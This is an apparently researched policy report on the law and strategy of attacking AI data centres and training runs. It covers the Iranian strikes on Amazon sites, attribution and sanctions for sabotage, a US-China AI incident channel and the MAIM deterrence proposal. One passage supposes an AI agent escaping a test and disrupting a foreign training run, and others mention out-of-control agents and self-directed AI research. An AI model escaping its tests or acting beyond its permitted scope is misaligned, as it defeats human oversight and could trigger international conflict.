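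Whether a data centre counts as military or civilian usually depends on its present use or its "purpose", which means its intended future use. An owner's contract with an army isn't enough to make it military, because the particular building has to serve the military. American ownership isn't enough either, as Human Rights Watch points out. Under the prevailing view, an attacker in doubt must treat the building as civilian.

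An attack on a military objective can still be unlawful. Under the rule of proportionality, the expected harm to civilians and their property must not be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Inconvenience doesn't count as harm, so an attacker may disregard people in Dubai being unable to open their banking apps. But it must count foreseeable deaths at a hospital that loses the systems keeping patients alive. The attacker must also take precautions, such as choosing a less destructive weapon if it would work as well.

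Lawyers disagree about buildings with both military and civilian uses. The United States and Israel treat the whole building as a military objective, so the attacker doesn't have to weigh the loss of civilian servers inside it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says that loss still counts in the proportionality assessment.

Backups complicate the second part of the test. If an army's data is also stored elsewhere, destroying one copy achieves little. Just Security says the advantage is still definite but smaller, which makes the strike harder to justify as proportionate. *Clouds of war* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, says the assessment of military advantage must not depend on backups. Otherwise a well-prepared army could make its data centres immune by copying everything.

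### The dispute over the Amazon sites

Whether Iran's strikes were lawful depends mainly on what the data centres were being used for, and there is little public evidence about that. Fortune cites reports that American forces used Claude, which runs on Amazon's cloud, to identify targets and simulate battles during the strikes on Iran. Those reports don't show which data centres it ran in. US rules generally require contractors to keep military data inside the United States or on American bases, unless an official authorises an exception. Just Security adds that armed forces like to run AI close to where they use it, to reduce delays, so any military work in the Gulf sites was more likely to be running AI than storing data. Emirati and Bahraini forces could also have used the sites, and their use would count too, because Iran's strikes had put it at war with both countries.

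Commentators differ more in their confidence about whether the strikes were lawful than in how they read the test. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) says there would be a serious case for calling a data centre a military objective if it materially sustained military intelligence, planning or AI targeting. Klonowska and Schmitt say the strikes were unlawful if the sites were neither in military use nor almost certain to be, but that public information is not enough for a definitive judgment. Desmarais's *Data centres are the new target in modern warfare* (2026) reports that Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute thinks the infrastructure was very likely purely civilian and the attack therefore unlawful.

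Moffet and Travers (2026), in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, go further, calling the Iranian strikes likely war crimes. They argue that even military use might not make such an attack lawful, because a bomb can't separate military servers from civilian ones in the same building. Their view is closer to the ICRC's position than to the American one, though even the ICRC would allow such an attack if the civilian harm were not excessive. The digital-rights group SMEX holds that data centres should never be lawful targets, but this is better understood as a proposal, since the law has no such exemption.

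Moffet and Travers may be too confident about war crimes, which require proof of what the attackers knew or intended. But the presumption of civilian status supports their view that Iran broke the law, because Iran needed good reason to think the sites were military before it attacked. Its stated aim was to find out what the sites did, which suggests that it had no such reason, and Klonowska and Schmitt say that this aim does not make an attack lawful. Moffet and Travers are more cautious about the American and Israeli strikes in Tehran, saying there is too little information to decide.

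The strikes in Bahrain may need different answers. If debris from another attack caused the first damage there, on 1 March, Iran had to weigh the expected damage to the data centre against the value of its real target. SMEX reports that further Iranian attacks damaged Amazon's facilities in Bahrain later in March and in April. The lawfulness of each attack depends on what Iran knew at the time. In July, Iran claimed that Amazon's site provided cloud services for US military intelligence. That would be a valid reason if true, but Iran has published no evidence.

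### A facility that trains civilian and military models

The same test applies to a training facility, but timing matters more. The Intercept (2026) asked whether Amazon's $11 billion site in Indiana had become a bomb factory, since Anthropic used the site's chips to build Claude. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a legal scholar visiting Harvard, replied that past training doesn't make a site a target, but current training might, for example if engineers there were fine-tuning a model to classify objects for military operations. Just Security reaches the same conclusion and adds that planned future use might also make a site a target.

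Suppose a site trains a general-purpose model from January to March, spends April adapting it for an army at war, and returns to civilian work in May. The site would probably be a military objective in April, and perhaps in March if the enemy had reliable information about the plan. In May it would probably be a civilian object again, unless the army had booked more time.

The training from January to March is harder to judge, because soldiers and schoolchildren may end up using the same weights. The US Defense Department's manual says that a contribution to military action need not be direct or proximate, so an enemy could argue that general training counts once an army depends on the model. A study group of the International Law Association, a body of legal scholars, requires a close connection with the fighting, which general training would usually lack. The American interpretation would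 leave American training facilities with less protection. Even under that interpretation, the enemy would need a definite advantage from the strike, and the chance that an unfinished model will help an army next year looks too speculative.

If a training facility became a military objective, proportionality might protect it less than it protects an ordinary cloud site, because hospitals and banks don't rely from minute to minute on a building that only trains models. The main harm to consider would be to staff, neighbours and, on the ICRC's view, any purely civilian machines. A site that also serves customers would have more protection.

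States are supposed to reduce the danger to civilians by keeping military work away from them where feasible. South Korea has a separate data centre for defence, and Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle run cloud regions or facilities exclusively for the Pentagon. Moffet and Travers think states have a duty to separate the buildings physically. Hickey and colleagues, lawyers at Mayer Brown, reply that many companies can't yet do this, especially when an army buys the same product as everyone else. Separating military and civilian work in software doesn't solve the problem if both run on the same machines. Moving military work to its own site would make that site an obvious target but give an enemy much less excuse for attacking the others.

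### AI researchers as civilians

Researchers and engineers at AI companies are civilians, so an enemy may not deliberately attack them except while they directly participate in hostilities. Hickey and colleagues set out the ICRC's three conditions for direct participation, all of which must be met. The act must be likely to harm the enemy's military, or to kill or injure people, or damage objects, that are protected from attack. It must cause that harm directly or be part of a coordinated operation that does. And its specific purpose must be to help one side at the expense of the other.

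Someone who designs a better training method fails at least the second condition, because many other people's decisions come between that work and any attack. An engineer who updates a targeting model during a battle, using that morning's images, is much closer to meeting all three. Hickey and colleagues warn that an aggressive adversary might extend the argument to anyone who refines models for identifying military targets. UNIDIR expects that armed forces may soon need civilian technicians at or near the front to maintain such systems, where their status would be harder to judge and they would be in more danger whatever that status was.

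A lawful attack on a military objective may kill a civilian who works inside it, but the attacker may not target him and must count his expected death when assessing whether the attack is proportionate. Once he goes home, he is no longer at a military objective, so following him there to kill him would be unlawful in almost every case.

Members of the armed forces don't have this protection. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives, including one from OpenAI, as part-time reserve officers. The ICRC regards reservists as civilians until they are called to active duty, but an enemy might attack them without checking whether they had been called up.

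In peacetime, a state that has an AI researcher killed abroad violates the researcher's right to life and the other country's sovereignty, whatever the researcher was building. The same rules apply to the killings of Iranian scientists between 2010 and 2012, unless Israel was responsible and was already in an armed conflict with Iran. The killings in June 2025 took place during a war, so their lawfulness depends on whether each scientist was a civilian. Helping to develop a weapon doesn't by itself end civilian status.

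## Diplomatic, economic and military penalties

Even where international law permits a response to sabotage, a government has to decide whether to respond. It usually first decides whether to name the state it holds responsible.

### Deciding whether to name a state

*Persistent Enforcement* (Hinck and Maurer, 2020) explains that a minister can accuse a state without meeting a fixed standard of proof, but American prosecutors who charge a foreign hacker must show probable cause to a grand jury or a judge and be ready to prove the case at a public trial.

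Waiting before imposing sanctions can prevent mistakes. On 29 December 2025 a cyberattack on Poland's energy grid failed. In February *Cyber Activity Balance 2025* (Bendiek, Hemmelskamp and Rottinger, 2026) linked it to Sandworm, a hacking unit of Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU. On 13 July Britain and EU members blamed a different Russian agency, Centre 16 of the FSB security service, according to the UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions*. If Britain and the EU members are right, a government that blamed the GRU in February would have had the right country but might have sanctioned the wrong officers.

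Part of the delay may have come from the need for countries to agree. A joint accusation is harder to dismiss, and the accused state can't easily retaliate against every country that makes it. But according to *Attribution* (2021), a study by the German foreign policy institute SWP, EU sanctions need the consent of all 27 members, and each member decides for itself who was responsible, while the EU only coordinates. SWP urged members to attribute attacks faster, because a late accusation sends a weaker signal.

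Publishing evidence can reveal how the government got it. When the FBI blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, it said it was withholding some evidence to protect its sources. Many security specialists doubted the accusation. The New York Times reported a few weeks later that American intelligence had been inside North Korean networks since 2010, which would explain why the FBI was confident but withheld evidence. A state that learns how it was caught can cut off the source, and the victim may then miss the next attack.

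Victims sometimes press for an accusation out of self-interest. Hinck and Maurer observe that a company can avoid awkward questions about its security by saying that a foreign state attacked it. Officials should consider this motive if an AI developer is the first to blame China for a ruined training run.

### Naming without a penalty

The accused state normally denies everything, so a government also has to know what it will do after making the accusation. James Lewis, an American cybersecurity expert, thinks accusing a state has no effect when "they know you're not going to do anything", as OODA Loop's *Hacking blame games don't work* (2024) reports.

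Naming attackers without punishing them could even weaken deterrence. In the first example from the simple model of when an attack is worthwhile, the victim had a 40% chance of responding once it had identified the attacker, and the attacker expected to gain 10. If the victim repeatedly names him and does nothing else, he might lower his estimate of that chance to 10%. His expected penalty would then fall from 40 to 10, and his expected gain would rise from 10 to 40. If the victim had kept quiet, he couldn't have told whether it was unwilling to respond or hadn't identified him.

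Supporters of naming attackers reply that it has other uses. Attackers who are accused learn that someone is watching them, and they have to find out how they were exposed and perhaps replace their tools, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why do states publicly attribute cyber intrusions*. Repeated accusations also show which conduct governments consider unacceptable, and a rule against that conduct may gradually form.

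The best example is commercial spying. In 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with stealing trade secrets from American companies, and the next year the two countries agreed not to steal commercial secrets by hacking. Hinck and Maurer say the agreement had broken down by late 2018. The United States had also been preparing sanctions before the agreement, so the case doesn't show that naming those responsible works without the threat of sanctions.

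Governments name the attacker more often after sabotage than after other cyber operations. SWP's *The Attribution Dividend* suggests this may be because the public can see the damage. A secretly corrupted training run would cause no visible damage, such as a blackout, so governments would face less public pressure to accuse anyone.

### Six responses and what followed

An hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, a cyberattack disabled tens of thousands of modems on the Viasat satellite network and cut remote monitoring of about 5,800 German wind turbines. In May the EU, Britain and the United States issued coordinated statements blaming Russia. The EU said only that it was considering further steps, so the statements did Russia little harm beyond some embarrassment. In December 2023 hackers severely disrupted Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, and Ukraine blamed Sandworm.

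**Expulsions** are a heavier penalty. In 2014, explosions at a Czech ammunition depot in Vrbětice killed two people, and for years they were publicly blamed on careless handling. In April 2021 the Czech government said that GRU officers were involved and expelled 18 Russian embassy staff. Russia expelled 20 Czechs. Prague then made Russia cut its embassy to the size of the Czech one in Moscow, which removed about 60 more people, and barred Russia's state nuclear company from bidding for a reactor contract worth billions of euros. Losing the chance to win that contract was probably the most expensive part for Russia. These penalties did not end Russian sabotage in Europe, since courts and governments have linked Russia to arson in several countries since 2022.

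Sanctions can target an organisation as well as individuals. In 2017 malicious software called Triton interfered with the safety systems of a Saudi petrochemical plant. Three years later the United States sanctioned a Russian government institute that it said had helped build the software. The sanctions froze any assets the institute had in the United States and banned Americans from doing business with it. As a military research institute, it may have had few American assets and little American business to lose. In March 2022 the FBI warned that the group behind Triton was still targeting energy companies.

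The EU has two sanctions regimes that could apply to sabotage of a training facility. One, created in 2019, covers cyberattacks from any country. The other, created in October 2024, covers Russia's "destabilising activities", including physical sabotage and disruption of critical infrastructure, and its sanctions list has grown quickly. Since May 2025 the second regime has also allowed the EU to target ships, aircraft, property and communications equipment, according to Babel's *EU extends sanctions against those involved in Russian hybrid attacks*. People listed under either regime face a travel ban and a freeze on their assets in the EU.

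| Date | People | Organisations | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 47 | 15 | The Sofia Globe's *Russian hybrid threats* (2025) |
| October 2026 | 80 | 20 | Eunews' *EU Council extends sanctions against Russia* (2026) |
| 16 November 2026 | 111 | 21 | Freedom Bunker's *EU Hits 30 More People With Sanctions* (2026) |

Many of those listed are broadcasters and propagandists, so the total is a poor measure of how many saboteurs the EU has sanctioned. The cyber list had 27 people and 12 organisations in November.

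The response to the Polish attack combined a joint accusation with sanctions. Britain listed 24 targets and the EU 13, under separate laws, according to ComplexDiscovery's *UK and EU impose first simultaneous cyber sanctions*. France also summoned the Russian ambassador, according to Ormiston's *Paris to summon Russia envoy over vast cyber campaign* (2026). By November, according to Freedom Bunker, Estonia had accused the GRU of ordering an attempt to sabotage a drone maker near Tallinn and announced that it would close every border crossing with Russia from 1 December. If the accusation is true, July's penalties did not stop Russia's wider campaign.

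**Indictments** mainly restrict where the accused can travel. In October 2020 the United States charged six officers of Sandworm, a GRU hacking unit, over attacks on the Winter Olympics and Ukraine's grid and over NotPetya, malware that caused billions of dollars of damage worldwide in 2017. The Council on Foreign Relations predicted that the charges would not change Russia's behaviour but would show allies that Washington meant to hold it accountable (*Indicting Russia's most destructive cyberwar unit*). None of the six has stood trial. In April 2022 Ukraine said it had stopped another Sandworm attack on its grid.

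Israel appears to have retaliated covertly in 2020. In April hackers tried to disrupt its water system, and Israeli officials suspected Iran. Two weeks later computers failed at Iran's Shahid Rajaee port, and ships and lorries queued for days. The Washington Post cited officials who said Israel was responsible, but Israel never claimed the attack. Hackers struck two small Israeli water installations in June, though Israel did not publicly identify them. Secrecy lets the other side back down without humiliation, but other potential attackers may never learn that anyone was punished.

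The United States used force against Iran in April 1988, four days after a mine damaged the warship in the ICJ's oil platforms case. American investigators had matched serial numbers on nearby mines to those on mines aboard an Iranian minelayer captured the year before. The US Navy destroyed two Iranian oil platforms and sank or crippled several ships, killing dozens of Iranians. Iran accepted a ceasefire with Iraq three months later, but it was also losing ground to Iraq, so the American attack may not have been the main reason.

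### Research on whether penalties work

Single cases can't show what a state would have done without the penalty. American officials have argued that publishing technical traces of attacks, such as the internet addresses hackers use, forces the hackers to replace their equipment. In *Can IOCs Impose Cost?*, Bouwman, Ethembabaoglu and colleagues (2025) tested this narrow claim on a large scale.

Bouwman and colleagues searched almost a year of records from government networks for traces published by two leading security companies. They looked at the 50 days before and after each trace was published. About 248,000 traces appeared in the records, and 81% of those never appeared after publication, so the attackers had apparently already abandoned the equipment. A given trace was 3.2 percentage points less likely to appear on any one day after publication than before.

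The drop is consistent with the officials' claim, but the statistical model explained only 8.2% of the variation, and the study could not show that publication caused the drop. Some matches may also have been false alarms. More importantly, the study measured the effect of commercial warnings to customers, which is different from a government publicly accusing a state.

Publicly exposing hacking groups once seemed to work better. When the security company Mandiant described a Chinese military hacking group in 2013, the group's servers immediately went quiet, but groups exposed later tended to switch equipment and continue, according to Dark Reading's *Disclosure Does Little to Dissuade Cyber Spies*.

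Hinck and Maurer counted 24 cases between 2014 and early 2020 in which the United States indicted a total of 93 foreigners linked to state hacking or online influence. Police had arrested about six of them. *Attribution by indictment* recounts that the Chinese businessman Su Bin, a hacker's associate, was arrested in Canada and pleaded guilty. Hinck and Maurer found the indictments' effect on governments unclear. They see more value in disrupting operations, because charges let police seize websites and accounts, and published details help other targets defend themselves.

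Sanctions have a longer research record, but most of it concerns goals other than stopping hacking. *Fighting Cyber Attacks with Sanctions* (2023) cites one study that judged 22% of 23 UN sanctions episodes successful, another that put the success rate of sanctions in general at 34%, and a third that found financial sanctions worked in up to 40% of cases. These figures cover disputes such as wars and weapons programmes, and the studies defined success differently, so they can't be used to predict whether sanctions will stop an intelligence service from hacking.

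A RUSI taskforce concluded that cyber sanctions don't stop attacks but can make them slower, riskier and more expensive, especially when they target the companies that host servers or move money for the hackers (Help Net Security, *Sanctions won’t stop cyberattacks, but they can still “bite”*). It found limited evidence that the EU's sanctions had caused serious financial disruption (Infosecurity Magazine, *Nation-State Cyber Ecosystems Weakened by Sanctions, Report Reveals*).

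In figures that Bendiek and colleagues took from a database of publicly reported cyber incidents, operations against EU targets fell 15%, from 211 in 2024 to 179 in 2025, while operations elsewhere fell 18%. If EU penalties had made a large difference, the EU figure should have fallen faster, but the comparison is rough, and the totals also include operations by criminals whom these penalties barely affect. Among operations attributed to Russian actors, the share involving disruption rose from 55% to 69%.

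### Attacks that never happened

All this research is limited because nobody can count the attacks that a threat prevented. Suppose hostile states consider 100 attacks a year and fear of punishment stops 60, so the public sees 40. Then a war leads those states to consider 200, and fear stops the same proportion. The public now sees 80 attacks and may conclude that deterrence is failing, although it is preventing twice as many.

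*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that serious cyberattacks were rare before AI came into wide use. It says attackers hold back because investigators often identify them, other countries can extradite them, and governments restrain their own hackers to avoid a diplomatic crisis. If so, studies that look only at attacks that took place leave out the people these pressures deterred. Holyrood's *UK sanctions destructive Russian cyber hackers targeting critical services* reports that Britain's cyber security agency handled more than 200 incidents affecting essential services in the year to May 2026 and linked about 75% to hostile states. These figures don't include any attacks that those states abandoned.

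But a government could use the same argument to defend any policy, however useless. Better evidence would be an intercepted discussion in which officials called off an attack because they feared the response, or a fall in attacks on countries that had adopted a penalty but not on similar countries that hadn't.

No government has publicly accused another of covertly sabotaging a frontier training run. This may be because states fear the consequences, because they do not yet think sabotage is worthwhile, or because someone has done it without being noticed.

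### When NATO might respond together

Under Article 5 of NATO's founding treaty, an armed attack on one member counts as an attack on all. Each ally must then help by taking "such action as it deems necessary", which need not include force. NATO said in 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger Article 5, and in 2016 that a hybrid attack, which mixes military and covert methods, could too. In 2021 it added that several smaller cyberattacks might together amount to an armed attack.

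NATO decides case by case whether an attack warrants a collective response, and has never published a threshold. If it did, attackers would know how much they could do safely. Without one, however, an attacker may bet that the 32 members won't all agree to respond, as they must.

In 2022, a cyberattack disrupted Albania's government services. Albania blamed Iran, cut diplomatic relations and expelled the Iranian embassy's staff. Its prime minister said he had considered invoking NATO's Article 5 but decided against it. Within days another cyberattack hit the police's border-control system, and Albania blamed Iran again.

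Article 5 also requires an armed attack, so it would cover a missile strike on a training facility in Texas but probably not arson or a corrupted training run. The EU has a separate duty of solidarity after terrorist attacks and disasters. Bendiek and colleagues ask when a long series of small cyberattacks would trigger that duty, but the treaties are unclear on this.

### American guarantees in the Gulf

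NATO's guarantee covers members' territory in Europe and North America, so it does not protect data centres in the Gulf. American commitments there vary by country. A 2023 agreement with Bahrain provides for immediate high-level talks on a joint response to outside aggression. The United States has called the United Arab Emirates a "major defense partner" since 2024, but that designation does not commit it to fight.

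The broadest published commitment is to Qatar. In an executive order of October 2025, Trump said the United States would regard an armed attack on Qatar's territory, sovereignty or critical infrastructure as a threat to its own peace and security. A large data centre might count as critical infrastructure, but the order doesn't define the term. A later president could also revoke the order.

None of these texts mentions privately owned AI facilities. Washington could still decide to defend Amazon's buildings or Stargate UAE, and Iran has to consider that. An explicit guarantee might deter a peacetime attack better. It would also encourage companies to build in dangerous places, because American taxpayers and soldiers would bear part of the risk.

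### The AI-incident channel with China

A threat of retaliation is dangerous if a government can mistake an accident for an attack. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a separate channel for communicating about "SI incidents". It said the leaders had agreed to use "SI", Trump's preferred term, instead of "AI", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

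China's version, published the next day, doesn't use that term for either. It refers to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both versions. The White House said the next talks would take place by November, while China said they would take place in November. These differences are small, but a government that wanted to avoid a difficult conversation could argue that an incident involving an ordinary AI agent was not a "superintelligence" incident.

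The White House did not say when the channel would open, which agencies would run it or what would justify using it. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said before the summit that officials were discussing out-of-control agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups.

*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported that by 11 November Bessent was saying the dialogue had begun and the two countries were establishing the channel. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release. The next day, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still described the channel as under development.

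Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that an AI agent from one country breaking into computers in the other was a likely reason to use the channel. Both governments would first need to require AI companies to report serious incidents domestically, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

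### How a warning could prevent a mistake

If an American company's agent escaped from a test and disrupted a training run in China, Chinese investigators would find an American model working from American servers. They might find the same thing after an attack by American intelligence. The US government could identify the agent to China, explain what it had been told to do, and list the accounts it had used. China could check these details against its own logs, much as Hugging Face and OpenAI matched their evidence.

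A guilty government could send a false warning, so a warning's value depends on how often that would happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China thinks an attack and an accident are equally likely, and expects the United States to send a prompt warning after 60% of accidents and a false one after 10% of attacks. A warning then lowers China's estimate of the probability of an attack from 50% to about 14%, while the absence of one raises it to about 69%. Once a channel exists, silence looks more suspicious, even if Washington is silent only because the company hasn't noticed what its agent did.

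Washington could easily go weeks without a warning to pass on, as it did after the Medicare portal break-in, so the channel should also let the victim ask questions and let the other side reply that it doesn't know yet but is investigating. It would also help if the company could shut the agent down while China watched the activity stop. An attacker could stop on request too, to make its story convincing, but it would have to give up the attack.

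Washington and Moscow have had a direct line since 1963, and in 2016 the Obama administration used a newer link, intended for cyber incidents, to warn Russia about interference in the American election. Such links work only if the other government is willing to answer. In February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined the call.

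## The proposal to use sabotage itself as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which states would threaten to attack each other's AI projects. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They thought states were likely to behave this way anyway, and wanted to make the result more stable.

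### The argument and the ladder

Superintelligence means AI that vastly outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state with sole control of it could quickly invent weapons that could overwhelm its rivals, perhaps even their nuclear forces. If that state lost control of the AI, its allies would be in danger too. Rivals couldn't rely on a promise to use superintelligence peacefully, so they would try to stop the project before it succeeded.

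*Superintelligence Strategy* warns most strongly about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people and design their own successors. A lead of a few months might then grow too large for anyone to close.

A threatened state would start by spying on its rival's project. It could then sabotage the project covertly, for example by degrading a training run so that it produced a disappointing model. If that failed, it could launch open cyberattacks and then bomb data centres, though Hendrycks and his co-authors thought bombing would probably be unnecessary. The last step is a wider conflict in which states threaten each other's assets outside AI. Ideally, fear of these steps would keep states from starting the most dangerous projects.

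To keep the threats under control, the proposal would have states tell each other which activities would provoke sabotage and how they would escalate. States would also build data centres far from cities, so that an attack killed fewer people, and let rivals verify what happened inside. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which presents the proposal, says that the United States has to make its threat clear for deterrence to work.

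Others had suggested attacking data centres to stop dangerous AI before MAIM was proposed. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky called in 2023 for an international moratorium on frontier AI, enforced if necessary by air strikes on data centres that violated it. Yudkowsky wanted force used to uphold an agreement, whereas under MAIM each state could act on its own judgment.

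Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument into three claims, with the United States as the leader in AI and China as the threatened state. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that its attacks will delay American AI by at least six months. If they do, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down to avoid a world war. The first two estimates imply a 42% chance of the delay, and all three imply about a 25% chance that the United States also backs down, though Delaney describes the 25% as the chance of the delay. The estimates are personal judgments, and they leave out the possibility that the threat of attack alone slows American development.

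### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would launch a nuclear attack because the other could still destroy it in response.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What a state threatens to do | Retaliate after an attack | Disrupt a project before it succeeds |
| What sets it off | A nuclear attack, which is hard to miss | A stage of research, which may be hard to see |
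| What the target loses | Its cities and armed forces | Its AI project, and more if the conflict grows |
| What the threatening state needs | Weapons that survive a first strike | Continued access to the project, or the means to strike it |
| What could weaken the threat | Strong missile defences | Secure, hidden or dispersed computing |
| How long it should last | Indefinitely | Some years, until verification can take over |

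Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that MAIM lacks the reliable retaliation and clear attribution of attacks that nuclear deterrence has. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that this is the wrong standard, because MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation. They compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme before Iran had a bomb.

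That answers the complaint about retaliation but exposes a different weakness. A state can avoid nuclear retaliation by never launching a nuclear attack. To avoid sabotage under MAIM, a state has to judge how much AI research its rival will tolerate, and the rival has to judge how much research is taking place.

### What MAIM asks of attribution

Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because a state has less reason to start a project that it expects someone to wreck, no matter who does it. This is a form of deterrence by denial that uses sabotage, rather than guards, to make success unlikely.

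The sabotage would have to be very reliable to deter a state, though. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project costs a state 20 and that success would be worth 100. If sabotage has a 50% chance of stopping it, the expected gain is 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30, so the state goes ahead. The chance of being stopped would have to exceed 80% to make the expected gain negative. MAIM's premise is that superintelligence is worth far more than ordinary projects. If success were worth 1,000, the chance would have to exceed 98%.

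In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise the related objection that a state would lose roughly as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well try. An extra penalty whenever sabotage succeeded could change that. In the first example, with an even chance of being stopped, an extra penalty above 60 would be enough to deter the state.

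A penalty changes behaviour as intended only if the target knows that someone attacked it, what provoked the attack, and what would make the attacks stop. The target usually also needs to know who is responsible, so that it can negotiate. Covert sabotage makes all of this hard to learn. If a secretly damaged run produces a poor model, the engineers may blame their own code, as the victims of Fast16 perhaps did, and try again. The sabotage would then delay their work without warning their government.

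Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that when talks fail, an attacker can use early sabotage to signal to a rival that it has gone too far. For that to work, the attacker has to give up some deniability. It could contact the other government privately and prove its role by revealing a detail that only the saboteur would know. But the target could then close the gap the attacker had used, and would have evidence to support a legal claim or justify retaliation.

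The attacker also has to persuade the target that compliance will end the sabotage. Large training runs often fail on their own, so a state that had complied might mistake the next ordinary fault for further sabotage.

If sabotage is deniable, the victim may also retaliate against the wrong country. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it has little chance of competing otherwise. If Russia did this secretly, American officials might blame China. Fear of failure can deter without attribution, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue, but the escalating warnings they recommend can't work well without it.

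### A model of strikes on AI computing

A published model estimates how long physical strikes on AI computing in the United States or China would delay superintelligence. It starts with the amount of "effective" computing that a given level of AI would require. This measure accounts for better algorithms as well as more chips, so a new method that halves the calculations needed doubles the effective computing of the same chips.

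The model takes chip growth from a forecast and uses Epoch AI's data to estimate how chips are distributed among sites. It starts with an estimate that China has about 14% of the world's AI computing, then lowers this to 9% by the time of the attack because the author expects some of China's routes to foreign chips to close. Progress in algorithms depends partly on computing, since researchers need chips for experiments. The model removes some of the computing and calculates how much later the country would reach a given level of AI.

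Destroying between 50% and 90% of a country's AI computing in a single attack caused surprisingly little delay, because new chips soon replaced the old ones. In a simpler, invented example, a country has one unit of computing and plans to have three after a year and nine after two. An attack destroys 0.9 units, leaving the country with as little computing as it had about two years earlier, but construction continues as planned. A year after the attack, the country has 2.1 units and is about four months behind schedule. Two years after the attack, it is about five weeks behind.

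Stopping the production of new chips caused a peak delay almost ten times as long as destroying existing computing did. But the effect shrank as superintelligence approached, because by then the country had installed most of the chips it needed. Combining both attacks made the delay depend less on timing. The delay was longest when the attacker also kept destroying 90% of new computing every month, which would amount to a sustained war. No attack in the final year before superintelligence delayed it by more than three years.

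The defender's reaction mattered almost as much as the attack. In one version, the government gave 90% of the surviving and newly built computing to its leading developer, which used it all for research instead of serving customers. This nearly cancelled the delay from a combined attack. After a weaker attack on chip production alone, the leading developer could end up with more computing than it would have had without an attack.

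The two countries are also in very different positions. A strike would have to hit several dozen targets. The author considers a Chinese first strike almost infeasible because China would have to hit more sites, its armed forces are less able to fight far from home, and the strike would damage its own supply of chips.

These results depend on assumptions that nobody can yet test: that AI will greatly accelerate AI research, that better algorithms help equally at every scale, and that the attacked country keeps building on schedule. Investors might instead refuse to pay for data centres that an enemy keeps bombing, which would lengthen the delay. The model covers only computing, so it leaves out researchers' deaths and most other effects of a war.

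Even so, it makes a permanent stalemate enforced by bombing look unrealistic. Hendrycks and Khoja promise only to postpone dangerous projects for some years while states arrange verification. A delay of one to three years might allow time for an agreement. But a country that had just been bombed would have strong reasons to move its AI projects into secret, military-controlled sites, and the author doubts that either side would use the time well.

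### Thresholds and hidden progress

AI can take over research gradually, so an intelligence recursion may not be a clear threshold. Delaney points out that a state could keep adding chips and enlarging its training runs in small steps, none of which would give its rival an obvious reason to act.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can still deter. They cite statements by American generals that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody has tested how destructive such an attack would have to be. The comparison supports MAIM less than it seems to, because both attacker and victim would know about a national blackout, while a government might not know that its rival's AI had begun to direct its own research.

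AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states will find each other's progress harder to observe than the MAIM proposal acknowledges. Hendrycks and Khoja replied in the same magazine, which Hendrycks edits. They agree that poor visibility is dangerous, but say it would be equally dangerous in any race for superintelligence, and that MAIM at least gives states a reason to accept monitoring.

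Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, state the condition for stability more precisely. States must detect and stop a dangerous project within its "breakout time", which is how long a country needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level. Suppose a rival takes four months to discover the project and two more to decide what to do and disrupt it. A breakout time of a year would leave six months to spare, but if better algorithms cut it to five months, the response would come a month too late.

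Nobody knows how long breakout would take. David Abecassis, a critic from MIRI, argues that an intelligence recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months or years, and that monitoring would let states choose an earlier threshold if necessary. Barnett and Scher suggest that countries could let each other monitor their AI work, or could gain time by cutting their computing capacity. They cite precedents in treaties that allowed reconnaissance flights or reduced fleets and nuclear arsenals.

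Large data centres may also become less essential. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that better algorithms, better chips and methods for training across many sites will eventually let developers go beyond today's frontier without huge facilities. Sabotage could slow that progress but probably couldn't stop it. Barnett and Scher add that some dangerous abilities might need only a little extra training of an existing model, which would give spies much less to notice than a new frontier training run.

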